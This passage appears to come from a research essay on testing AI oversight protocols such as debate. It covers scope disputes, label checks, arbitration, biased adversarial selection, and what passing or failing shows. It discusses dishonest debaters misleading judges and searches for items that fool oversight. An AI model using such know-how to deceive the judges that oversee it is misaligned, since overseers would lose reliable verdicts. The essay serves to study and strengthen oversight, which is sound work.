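The team's question about a floating ice cube illustrates the problem. When the ice melts in fresh water, the water level stays the same. Suppose a task-setter moves the ice to a tank of seawater and keeps the same official answer. That answer is now wrong, because fresh meltwater is less dense than seawater. It takes up slightly more room than the seawater the ice displaced, so the level rises. The organisers will record a failure for a judge who correctly says that it rises. They can reword the question for the next test, but they still have to decide whether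 to correct or drop this result.

In a scope dispute, both sides accept the answer to a question, but the protocol's designers say they never meant it for questions of that kind. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies. Videos show what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team excluded such questions, which is reasonable for a method that breaks arguments into smaller ones. But a judge who watched the video would know the answer in seconds, so a rule allowing debaters to submit recordings would bring the question within scope.

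Authors can also object that a task violates the assumptions of their theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols in which a single AI system, with no opponent, convinces a checker who consults human judgement only a few times. One of its guarantees covers robust tasks, in which changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the result. Suppose a task-setter picks a contract with 200 clauses, one of which makes it worthless. A checker who samples 20 clauses at random has a 10% chance of finding the bad one. Chen, Kalai and Xi could correctly reply that this task isn't robust. But their paper introduces the problem with the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so a reader might reasonably expect the protocol to handle contracts. The paper suggests making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the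 majority answer, but that wouldn't help here because the bad clause would still account for only one judgement in 200.

The same paper criticises debate for relying on the assumption that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. If a task-setter pairs a skilled liar with a weak honest debater, the researchers who proposed debate can object that this breaks the assumption. The task-setter can answer that nobody can guarantee equal skill or honesty when the protocol is in use.

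In a difficulty dispute, a protocol's authors say that no judge could have succeeded at the task, whatever help the protocol gave. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin toss that both debaters see and the judge doesn't. If one debater says heads and the other says tails, the judge has nothing to check, so a score of 50% on such questions is no evidence about the debate rules. The judge has almost as little to go on in the picture game, but in informal play the honest debater won most of the time by narrowing the disagreement until one pixel could settle it. Authors who call a task impossible should therefore have to explain why no fact available to the judge could have settled it.

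A task can also look impossible because of a fault in the protocol. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. Irving and Askell could have rejected the question as too hard for a layperson, but they instead let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate, which fixed the problem. Barnes and Christiano similarly treated obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, as a weakness of debate, not a reason to discard their physics questions.

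### What the two sides can agree before the test

Authors can prevent many scope disputes by publishing a scope statement before anyone picks the tasks. For a debate protocol, the statement might limit tasks to questions with one answer that experts can confirm, where the debaters can quote or demonstrate evidence and the judge has at least 10 minutes. It should also state any requirements for the debaters, such as equal ability.

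If the scope statement is vague, the authors could reinterpret it after a failure. To test the wording, two people with no stake in the result could separately sort 50 sample questions into those inside the scope and those outside it. If they disagree about 15, the authors should rewrite the statement. The task-setter could also show the authors the chosen domain and a few sample items before the test and ask for objections. Showing them every item would be risky, because they could run the protocol privately and object only to the items on which it failed.

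Psychologists have tried something similar in adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing theories design a study together. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project*, Daniel Kahneman's original rules required both sides to agree in advance that the test was fair and that it could change their minds.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, partly because the two sides had to discuss methods at length, but they reported few serious conflicts. They rarely abandoned their original theories. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied to the survey, so it probably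 understates how often the two sides fail to agree on a test.

Both sides may agree on a test in advance and still argue about what the result means. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for a large test of two theories of consciousness, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of both theories had agreed on pass and fail criteria with a neutral group. Neither theory's central prediction survived intact, but the organisers declined to give a verdict, and supporters of one theory published their own interpretation of the data. A test of an oversight protocol should leave less room for such disputes if both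 sides agree on a numerical pass mark, but the protocol's authors could still blame a failure on the judges or the software.

Blind label checks address doubtful official answers. Specialists answer every item without seeing the official answer or the protocol's verdict, and the organisers correct or remove bad items before scoring. If two specialists each spend 20 minutes on each of 500 items, the check takes about 333 hours of their time. It can still miss an error in the official answer if both specialists make the same one. For example, two physicists who remember that melting ice leaves the water level unchanged may both give that answer for ice floating in seawater, where it is wrong.

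The specialists should also be independent of the authors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a comparison of methods for grading AI agents, the second person labelling the cases worked for the same organisation as the author. The author acknowledges that an outsider would have been more independent. The two labellers initially agreed on only 65% of labels for one of the three criteria, which at least suggests that the colleague didn't simply copy the author's judgements.

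To rule out impossible questions, the organisers could ask an expert to answer each one first. But an expert who sees the coin will always answer the coin-toss question correctly, so this check would approve it even though the judge can't see the coin. The organisers therefore also need to give another person the best honest argument they can write, along with only the evidence that the judge could check. If that person can't tell which answer is right, the question is probably unfair.

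Writing a good argument for every item would be expensive. The check would also remove questions too hard for any available expert, which are the questions oversight protocols are ultimately meant for. It might remove questions that a good protocol could already handle, too. On the medical questions in FindTheFlaws, for example, the best model identified flaws far more often than the human experts did.

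### Reviewing only the contested items

Checking every label is expensive, so organisers may prefer to wait for the results and review only the items the authors dispute. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, advises against a similar shortcut in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The main example in the guidance has 220 patients, who each take a new test and an older, imperfect one.

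The two tests disagree about nine patients. A more reliable method shows that the new test was right about eight of them. If researchers correct only those eight cases, the new test appears almost perfect:

| Comparison | Patients in agreement | Share of 220 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New test and old test | 211 | 95.9% |
| After correcting only the disagreements | 219 | 99.5% |
| New test and the patients' true condition | 212 | 96.4% |

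The corrected figure is too high because both tests were wrong about seven other patients, and nobody rechecked the cases on which they agreed. Reviewing only disagreements can raise the agreement but never lower it. Even tossing a coin for each of the nine patients would raise the agreement to about 98% on average.

In a protocol test, the answer key takes the place of the older test. Reviewers who look only at failures will find cases where the judge was right and the key was wrong, but miss cases where both were wrong. The audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has this limitation. The auditors reviewed 150 attempts by AI agents to operate a computer that benchmarks had scored as failures. They could estimate how many failures were really successes but, as they acknowledge, not how many successes were really failures.

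Organisers can reduce this bias by mixing a random sample of successes into the review without telling reviewers which items are which. In the medical example, about 3% of the cases in agreement were wrong, so a sample of 60 would contain around two errors. That would be enough to reveal the problem but would give only a rough estimate of its size.

### Choosing an arbiter

SV-COMP, a yearly contest for software that tries to prove whether programs meet a requirement, has settled disputes over tasks for years. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, which had 36,402 tasks in the programming language C alone. Anyone can contribute tasks. During a training period, teams test their tools on the tasks, see the results and report faulty tasks. The organisers freeze the collection about two weeks before this period ends, then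 run the final versions of the tools.

Teams can still challenge a task after seeing the final results. If the organisers change the task, they exclude it from the scores, so a successful challenge can cancel a loss but can't earn points. Teams have good reason to look for errors in the official answers. A tool earns 2 points for correctly proving that a program meets its requirement and loses 32 for a wrong proof, so if the official answer is wrong, the tool can lose 32 points for a correct proof.

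At SV-COMP, a jury helps the organisers settle disputes. *Program Committee / Competition Jury* (2026) shows that every member except the two chairs represents a registered tool, so the jury isn't neutral. This may work because the teams have competing interests. If one team wants to remove a task it failed, teams that solved the task have a reason to defend it. A test of a single oversight protocol would have no rival teams, so the protocol's authors and their friends could more easily dominate a jury of specialists.

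An arbiter from outside the field would have less at stake but might not understand the protocol. The organisers could ask each side to nominate a specialist and have those two choose a third. The organisers would have to pay for the arbiters' time, and in a small field, all three might have worked with one side or hope to. Arbiters should rule without knowing whether the protocol passed the task, although they may guess, because authors rarely challenge tasks their protocol passed.

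Arbitration becomes harder when no person can confirm the official answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, tried a procedure for this situation with mathematics questions written by AI models:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. The other models try to find a flaw in the question or the answer, and a single confirmed flaw removes the question.
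2. Another model answers the question, and the question's author either accepts the answer or names a specific error in it.
3. If the author names an error, the two models can debate it. A panel of models not involved in the dispute then votes.
4. If the panel isn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decide. If they can't, the organisers drop the case.

Eight models wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. People spent about 90 hours making decisions. They had to check only specific complaints, such as whether a counterexample worked, rather than whole solutions.

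The procedure can still accept wrong answers. Marro and colleagues used a stronger model to compare pairs of answers to the same question, where both answers had survived criticism. It judged about 4% of the pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. These conflicts mostly involved a weak model and were almost absent between the strongest models.

A model that is likely to lose also has an incentive to call the question badly posed, because it isn't penalised for a dropped case. The procedure is itself a form of critique and debate before a weaker judge. If organisers used it to settle disputes in a test of debate, the same misleading arguments might sway both the arbiters and the judges they were checking.

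### Reporting disputed results

When a dispute is unsettled, the organisers can publish several scores. Suppose a judge in a debate protocol answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, and the authors dispute 30 of the 50 failures.

| How the 30 disputed items count | Score |
| --- | --- |
| As failures | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Not at all | 150 of 170 (88%) |
| As successes | 180 of 200 (90%) |

Leaving out the disputed items as a compromise would favor the protocol here almost as much as counting them all as successes, because the authors disputed only failures. If reviewers who didn't know the results had picked out 30 doubtful items, about three quarters would probably have been successes, and leaving them out would have kept the score near 75%. If the pass mark is 80%, whether the protocol passes depends on how the disputed items are counted, and readers need to know that.

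The FDA suggests a similar approach for medical tests that give unclear results, which is to calculate performance once with those results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. It also recommends reporting how many cases were omitted and keeping results for patients outside the test's intended use separate from the main figures. An oversight test could report out-of-scope tasks in their own table, so that they don't lower the main score but readers can still see how the protocol performs on the wrong kind of question.

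Sometimes the disputes do not affect the overall result. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, removing every label that had needed a further decision did not change the overall ranking of four grading methods. It did change the ranking on one of the three criteria, so the paper gives no firm ranking for that criterion.

Reporting a range is easy, but authors can widen it by disputing more items and then quote the most favourable figure. The organisers should say in advance which score is the main one. They could also give the authors a fixed number of challenges and take one away whenever the arbiter rejects an objection. If the limit were too low, real errors would stay in the test, so it should depend on how many bad labels the blind checks found.

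### How narrow can a scope be?

None of these remedies settles how much a scope statement should cover. Suppose a debate protocol's authors state in advance that it covers only questions that a single quotation can answer, and it passes every fair test. It would still be nearly useless, because a judge with a search tool could probably find the quotation without a debate. *Keep your enemies close* criticises a similar habit among behavioural scientists, who can choose definitions that protect their favourite theories from rejection.

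But every protocol needs some limit on its scope. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof that no protocol with a single AI system can efficiently check every task that depends on consulting human judgement. Debate in its original form can't settle questions beyond PSPACE. Letting debaters question saved copies of each other extends this limit in theory but doesn't remove it. If the scope is unlimited, a task-setter can choose a question that no judge could answer, such as the coin toss. The protocol is then certain to fail, and its authors learn nothing new.

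Researchers who design a protocol with a mathematical guarantee have a good reason to keep its scope narrow. If the proof covers only stable arguments, which can survive small errors in their parts, claiming more would be misleading. Critics can reply that a model in training will answer all kinds of questions, and that people may not know which of them have stable arguments. If the protocol's users can't tell when a question falls outside the proof's scope, limiting that scope doesn't protect them.

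For practical use, a scope statement should rely on features that someone can recognise without knowing the answer. "Questions about English stories of up to 6,000 words" meets this condition, but "questions whose correct answer has a stable argument" usually doesn't, unless the protocol can detect an unstable argument and decline to give a verdict. In that case, the organisers should report how often it declines, because a protocol could avoid every error by never giving a verdict.

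The organisers can also measure how much useful work a protocol's stated scope leaves out. They could ask likely users for 1,000 tasks they want to oversee and count how many fall within that scope. Suppose one protocol covers 50 of these tasks and gives the right verdict on 98% of them, while another covers 600 and is right on 88%. The narrow protocol makes about one mistake and leaves 950 tasks unchecked, while the broad one makes about 72 mistakes and leaves 400 unchecked. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does and whether people have another way to check the remaining tasks.

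## What does passing or failing such a test establish?

Suppose an outsider finds a question on which a debate leads the judge to the wrong answer, and independent specialists confirm that the question was fair. The result shows that the protocol can fail, but the claims that it fails often and that a rival protocol would do better each need separate evidence.

A single counterexample refutes a claim that the honest side always wins on a certain kind of question. It may also matter more for an oversight protocol than for a translation system, because if a trick works once by luck, training on the judge's verdicts could make it common. The damage then depends on how many other questions the trick works on.

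To estimate how common failures are, testers need a random sample of the items the protocol will face in use, rather than the results of an adversarial search. If 12 of 400 randomly sampled items end in a wrong verdict, the failure rate is about 3%, give or take 1.7 percentage points.

A comparison between two protocols needs items that don't favour either one, and a search for failures seldom produces such items.

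### Evidence from older language models

In 2021, researchers studied the comparison problem with language models that are now long out of date. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, mostly used a program to pick hard items out of existing datasets:

1. They partly trained a language model, the adversary, on a task and recorded its internal representation of each item.
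2. They trained many simple classifiers on these representations, each on a random part of the training data.
3. They removed the test items that most of the classifiers got right.
4. They repeated the process until there was little left to remove.

They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on what remained of four datasets. Two of the datasets covered inference, as in *Adversarial NLI*, and two covered common sense.

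The remaining items were harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one full inference dataset, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would give about 33%.

However, the models' ranking depended on which adversary did the filtering. On the inference datasets, strong adversaries left all the models with similar scores, so a few items could change a model's rank. Stronger models still tended to do better on the common-sense datasets, but the exact order varied there too. Filtering also hurt the model used as the adversary more than the others. When Phang and colleagues used a model to filter the items, that model fell several places unless it was among the weakest, and it never rose.

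Stronger adversaries also left more items on which the human labellers were closely split. Five workers had labelled each inference item, and the dataset's makers had accepted a label if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Phang and colleagues had much weaker evidence on items written by people. They used the questions from *Beat the AI* and *Adversarial NLI*, whose writers had tried to fool a particular model. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two *Adversarial NLI* rounds written against it, while most other models scored near chance. But these writers had targeted only two of the 18 models, and neither was among the strongest. Phang and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion about human writers, and their finding that rankings are unstable applies mainly to automatic filtering.

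Samuel Bowman, who also worked on that study, argues more generally in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model ever makes mistakes, someone can build a test from those mistakes alone, and the model will score zero. Bowman points out that this is also true of people, since a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority label and would score zero on a test made only of those disagreements. He treats the comparison of models as a largely separate question.

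### How much of the difficulty comes from selection

A randomised experiment from the same year lets us separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeed. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 online workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned the workers to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model involved. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay.

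The table shows how often two models, trained on the same earlier dataset, gave exactly the right answer. All the new questions are about passages on which writers had fooled BERT at least once.

| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the earlier dataset | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| New, written with no model involved | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| New, written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 29.6% | 28.6% |
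| New, and did fool BERT | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Asking people to fool BERT lowered its score by only about 3 points. Discarding the attempts that failed to fool it then lowered the score to zero. RoBERTa did about as well as BERT on the first three sets, but anyone who saw only the last row would think RoBERTa was better.

Selection also changed the subject matter. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that BERT answered wrongly. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them. The share of failures on a topic therefore can't show how often that topic comes up in use.

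Kaushik and colleagues mainly studied whether adversarial questions make good training material. Models trained on them usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on ordinary datasets from elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 such ordinary datasets after training on new ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it. Developers who use failures found by outsiders to repair an oversight protocol could run into the same problem, so they should also retest it on ordinary items.

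### Two equally good protocols

The same thing can happen with oversight protocols. Suppose protocols A and B each give the right verdict on 80% of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. A fails on 200 items, and B is right on about 80% of those, as it is on any others. If the organisers keep only A's failures as their test set, the recorded scores are:

| Items | Protocol A | Protocol B |
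| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| The 200 that A got wrong | 0% | about 80% |
| The 200 that B got wrong | about 80% | 0% |

The organisers could make either protocol look far better by choosing which one to attack. If A's errors were pure chance, A would score about 80% again when rerun on its 200 failures with new judges.

AI systems tend to fail on the same things, so it is generous to assume that their errors are independent. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that eight models all failed the same 16% of its items in each of three runs. If each model failed a random half of the items, all eight would fail together on only 0.4%. According to *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive reasoning about images, when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. RoBERTa's 7.3% in the experiment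 by Kaushik and colleagues also suggests that it shared most of BERT's errors. However, some of those questions may have had bad answers, since checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions in the experiment.

Shared errors make the distortion smaller. If B also fails on 120 of A's 200 failures, A scores 0% on those items and B scores 40%, which is still a large gap between two equally good protocols. The gap disappears only if B fails on every item that A failed on. Two protocols with the same judge and debaters would probably share many errors, so the gap between them might be fairly small.

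Selecting questions against one model can carry over poorly to another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions against Claude Haiku 4.5, aiming for items that a model couldn't answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, Haiku got only 20.4% of the resulting items right, while GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5%. GPT-5.6 is also a better model, so selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

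Using a model to build a test doesn't always cause this problem. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to create tasks that test whether models write secure code, then used a different group of models to create 40 more. The tested models ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation above 0.9, and models had no systematic advantage or disadvantage on the set they had built. A task-setter can probably let a model help write items, as long as nobody discards the ones that model gets right.

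### Making the comparison fairer

Organisers can select against both protocols by combining their lists of failures. In the example with independent errors, A and B share 40 failures, so the combined list has 360 different items. Each protocol is right on 160 of them, or 44%. The tie is correct, but the 44% has no meaning by itself.

The organisers should put equal effort into attacking each protocol, even if this produces unequal numbers of failures. Suppose protocol A's true accuracy is 80% and protocol B's is 90%. A search through the same 1,000 items finds 200 failures for A and 100 for B, and on the combined set of failures A scores 29% and B 64%. If the organisers stop at 100 failures for each, A scores 42% and B 47%, so most of B's advantage disappears.

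Equal effort also means counting attempts in the same way. An item that misleads one judge in ten will mislead at least one of ten judges 65% of the time. If one team reports first attempts and another reports the best of ten, the second team's protocol will look much weaker even if the two are equally good. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this argument about red teams that try to get AI systems to misbehave. They compare the mistake to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. Attack success rates are comparable only if they validly measure the same quantity, so researchers have to specify the attackers' resources, information and limits.

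Another option is to select questions that the judge gets wrong alone, much as QuALITY selected questions that hurried readers got wrong. This doesn't target either protocol, but it can still favour the less accurate one. Suppose the judge alone is right 60% of the time. Protocol A corrects 70% of the judge's mistakes but also talks the judge out of 20% of its correct answers, for an overall accuracy of 76%. Protocol B corrects only half the mistakes but leaves all the correct answers intact, so its accuracy is 80%. On the questions that the judge got wrong alone, A scores 70% and B 50%. Adding a random sample of questions that the judge got right alone would reveal the harm A does.

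Testing on new items of the same kind is usually more informative than reusing the original failures. Suppose most of A's failures involve percentages. Someone who doesn't know the verdicts writes 200 new questions about percentages, and the organisers run both protocols on all of them. If A scores 80%, its earlier failures were probably mostly due to chance. If A scores 50% and B scores 80%, A has a real weakness with percentages. B might still have an equally serious weakness that nobody looked for. The organisers would also need other evidence on how often percentages come up in practice.

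Small changes in wording can produce or remove a failure. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the problems the median model failed in their original wording, it answered 64% correctly in at least one other wording and 28% correctly in most of the wordings. It also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally answered correctly. An organiser who reworded only the failures would therefore make the model look better than it is.

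The mix of topics in the fresh items also matters. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing how researchers sampled questions moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and often changed its rank. Nobody had picked those questions to defeat a particular model, so even a fair comparison of two protocols may apply only to a similar mix of tasks.

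### How long a failure lasts

Bowman also complains that researchers treat old failures as limits of current systems. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could alter reading-comprehension items so that they fooled the best systems of the time but not people. Models from 2019 made about half as many errors on the same material, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

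Scores can rise quickly on questions chosen because earlier models failed them. This happened with Humanity's Last Exam, on which Jiang and colleagues found that debate performed so badly. Its organisers automatically rejected any question that the models they tried could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and the organisers kept 2,500 after expert review. The top score rose from 8.3% when the exam came out in January 2025 to 48.4% by February 2026.

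*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a newer exam with questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team wrote questions in May and June 2026, gave each one to five models, four times per model, and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. They then built groups of four closely related prompts around the selected questions. The final exam has 544 prompts.

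By November, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months. But some of the high scores may come from the mild selection rule. A question could qualify because the weakest of the five models got it wrong once in 20 attempts, so it may have been easy for the others from the start.

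The models still differed in consistency. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, 12 models from three companies scored between 18.6% and 92.4%. The top five averaged 85.8%, with a low of 80.5%. All 12 would have looked almost equally capable if they had needed only one success in four tries, since each scored at least 98.5% on that measure.

Organisers of an oversight test could measure consistency by giving each item to several judges and running a new debate each time. Suppose two protocols are both right 90% of the time. One always fails on the same 10% of items, and the other has a 10% chance of failing on any item. A majority vote of three judges would raise the second protocol's accuracy to about 97% but would not change the first's. The first is also more dangerous in training, because a model could learn which items reliably fool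 the judge.

Google is asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with a deadline of December 15. An oversight contest would also need new tasks over time.

### What a pass is worth

If outsiders search for failures and find none, the value of that result depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. Suppose a protocol has a weakness that a given group would find about once in 100 hours of searching. That group would have an 18% chance of finding it in 20 hours and would need about 300 hours for a 95% chance. A less skilled group might need thousands of hours, and a group that never considers the right kind of task might not find it at all.

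A report of a pass should therefore include:

- the searchers' expertise, their experience with the protocol and any ties to its authors;
- the hours they spent and the number of attempts they made, including those they abandoned;
- whether they could see the debates and the judges' reasoning, question the judges, or train their own debater;
- their pay for a failure;
- the kinds of task they tried, and any that the rules excluded.

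What outside parties are allowed to choose can matter as much as how much time they have. The volunteers whom Barnes invited to play dishonest debaters at OpenAI could choose their arguments but not the physics questions. If they had all lost, the result would have been very weak evidence about debates on other questions.

Organisers could also test the searchers by secretly giving them a version of the protocol with a known fault, such as a model judge told to favour whichever side quotes more often. If the searchers don't find this fault in 50 hours, their failure to find anything in 50 hours with the real protocol is weak evidence that it is sound. If they do find it, finding nothing in the real protocol is more reassuring, but only about faults that are no harder to find.

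Models can do some of the searching. Experimenters can train a debater to win verdicts that a fully informed judge would reject, which shows whether the protocol holds up against a system trying to beat it. A protocol that has passed only with cooperative models hasn't been tested in the situation it is meant for.

If a protocol gives the right verdict on all 300 items in a random sample, its error rate on such items is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding failures, but the test would probably miss a weakness that affects one item in 10,000.

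Testers may also want to know how likely the next trial is to reveal a new type of failure. A classic estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If five types of failure each appeared only once in 1,000 random trials, the chance that the next trial will reveal a new type is roughly 0.5%. A developer who keeps checking this estimate and stops as soon as it looks low may stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

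Their basic guarantee requires tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as in actual use. An extension covers tasks drawn from a different distribution, but it would probably be hard to apply to outside writers, because nobody knows how likely a writer was to think of each item. The method also needs a way to recognise failures. Li, Hays and colleagues allow an automatic grader to replace some of the checks, but not all of them, so the method can't certify a protocol on questions whose answers nobody can confirm.

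### Why an explanation matters

No test with known answers can include the questions that oversight protocols are ultimately meant for. Some researchers who run sandwiching experiments therefore argue that a good result carries over to other tasks only if the experimenters can explain how the protocol made up for the judge's weaknesses and why the same mechanism would work elsewhere.

Suppose non-experts have to judge a long engineering report. They might skip pages, miss an error in a calculation, or see a serious fault and dismiss it because they like the design. A critic can deal with the first two problems by pointing to the right page, but that may not help with the third. If the test reports cover subjects the judges don't care about, critique could pass the test easily and then fail on a project they badly want to approve.

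A partial explanation for debate's success in the hidden-story experiments is that the judge can rely on checked quotations. If this is right, debate should help where short quotations can settle a question, and help less where there is nothing to quote or the judge already has all the evidence. The results from Kenton and colleagues fit this prediction. So the success on stories is reasonable evidence that debate would help with other documents the judge can't read, but weak evidence that it would help with mathematics.

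One objection is that researchers can invent a plausible explanation for any result after they have seen it. They could instead test the protocol on many randomly drawn domains, and a pass on most of them would support using it on similar ones. This is probably better evidence for tasks that people can already check. But the sample can't include harder tasks that people can't yet check, and testing more domains of the same kind doesn't justify extending the result to those tasks.

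Outside task-setters can help expose an invented explanation of a protocol's results. Before the test, the researchers would write down which features of a task should make the protocol succeed or fail. The task-setter would then choose some domains of each kind. If the protocol does well on all of them, its score is excellent but the researchers' explanation is wrong, so they have less reason to expect the same success on questions that nobody can check.
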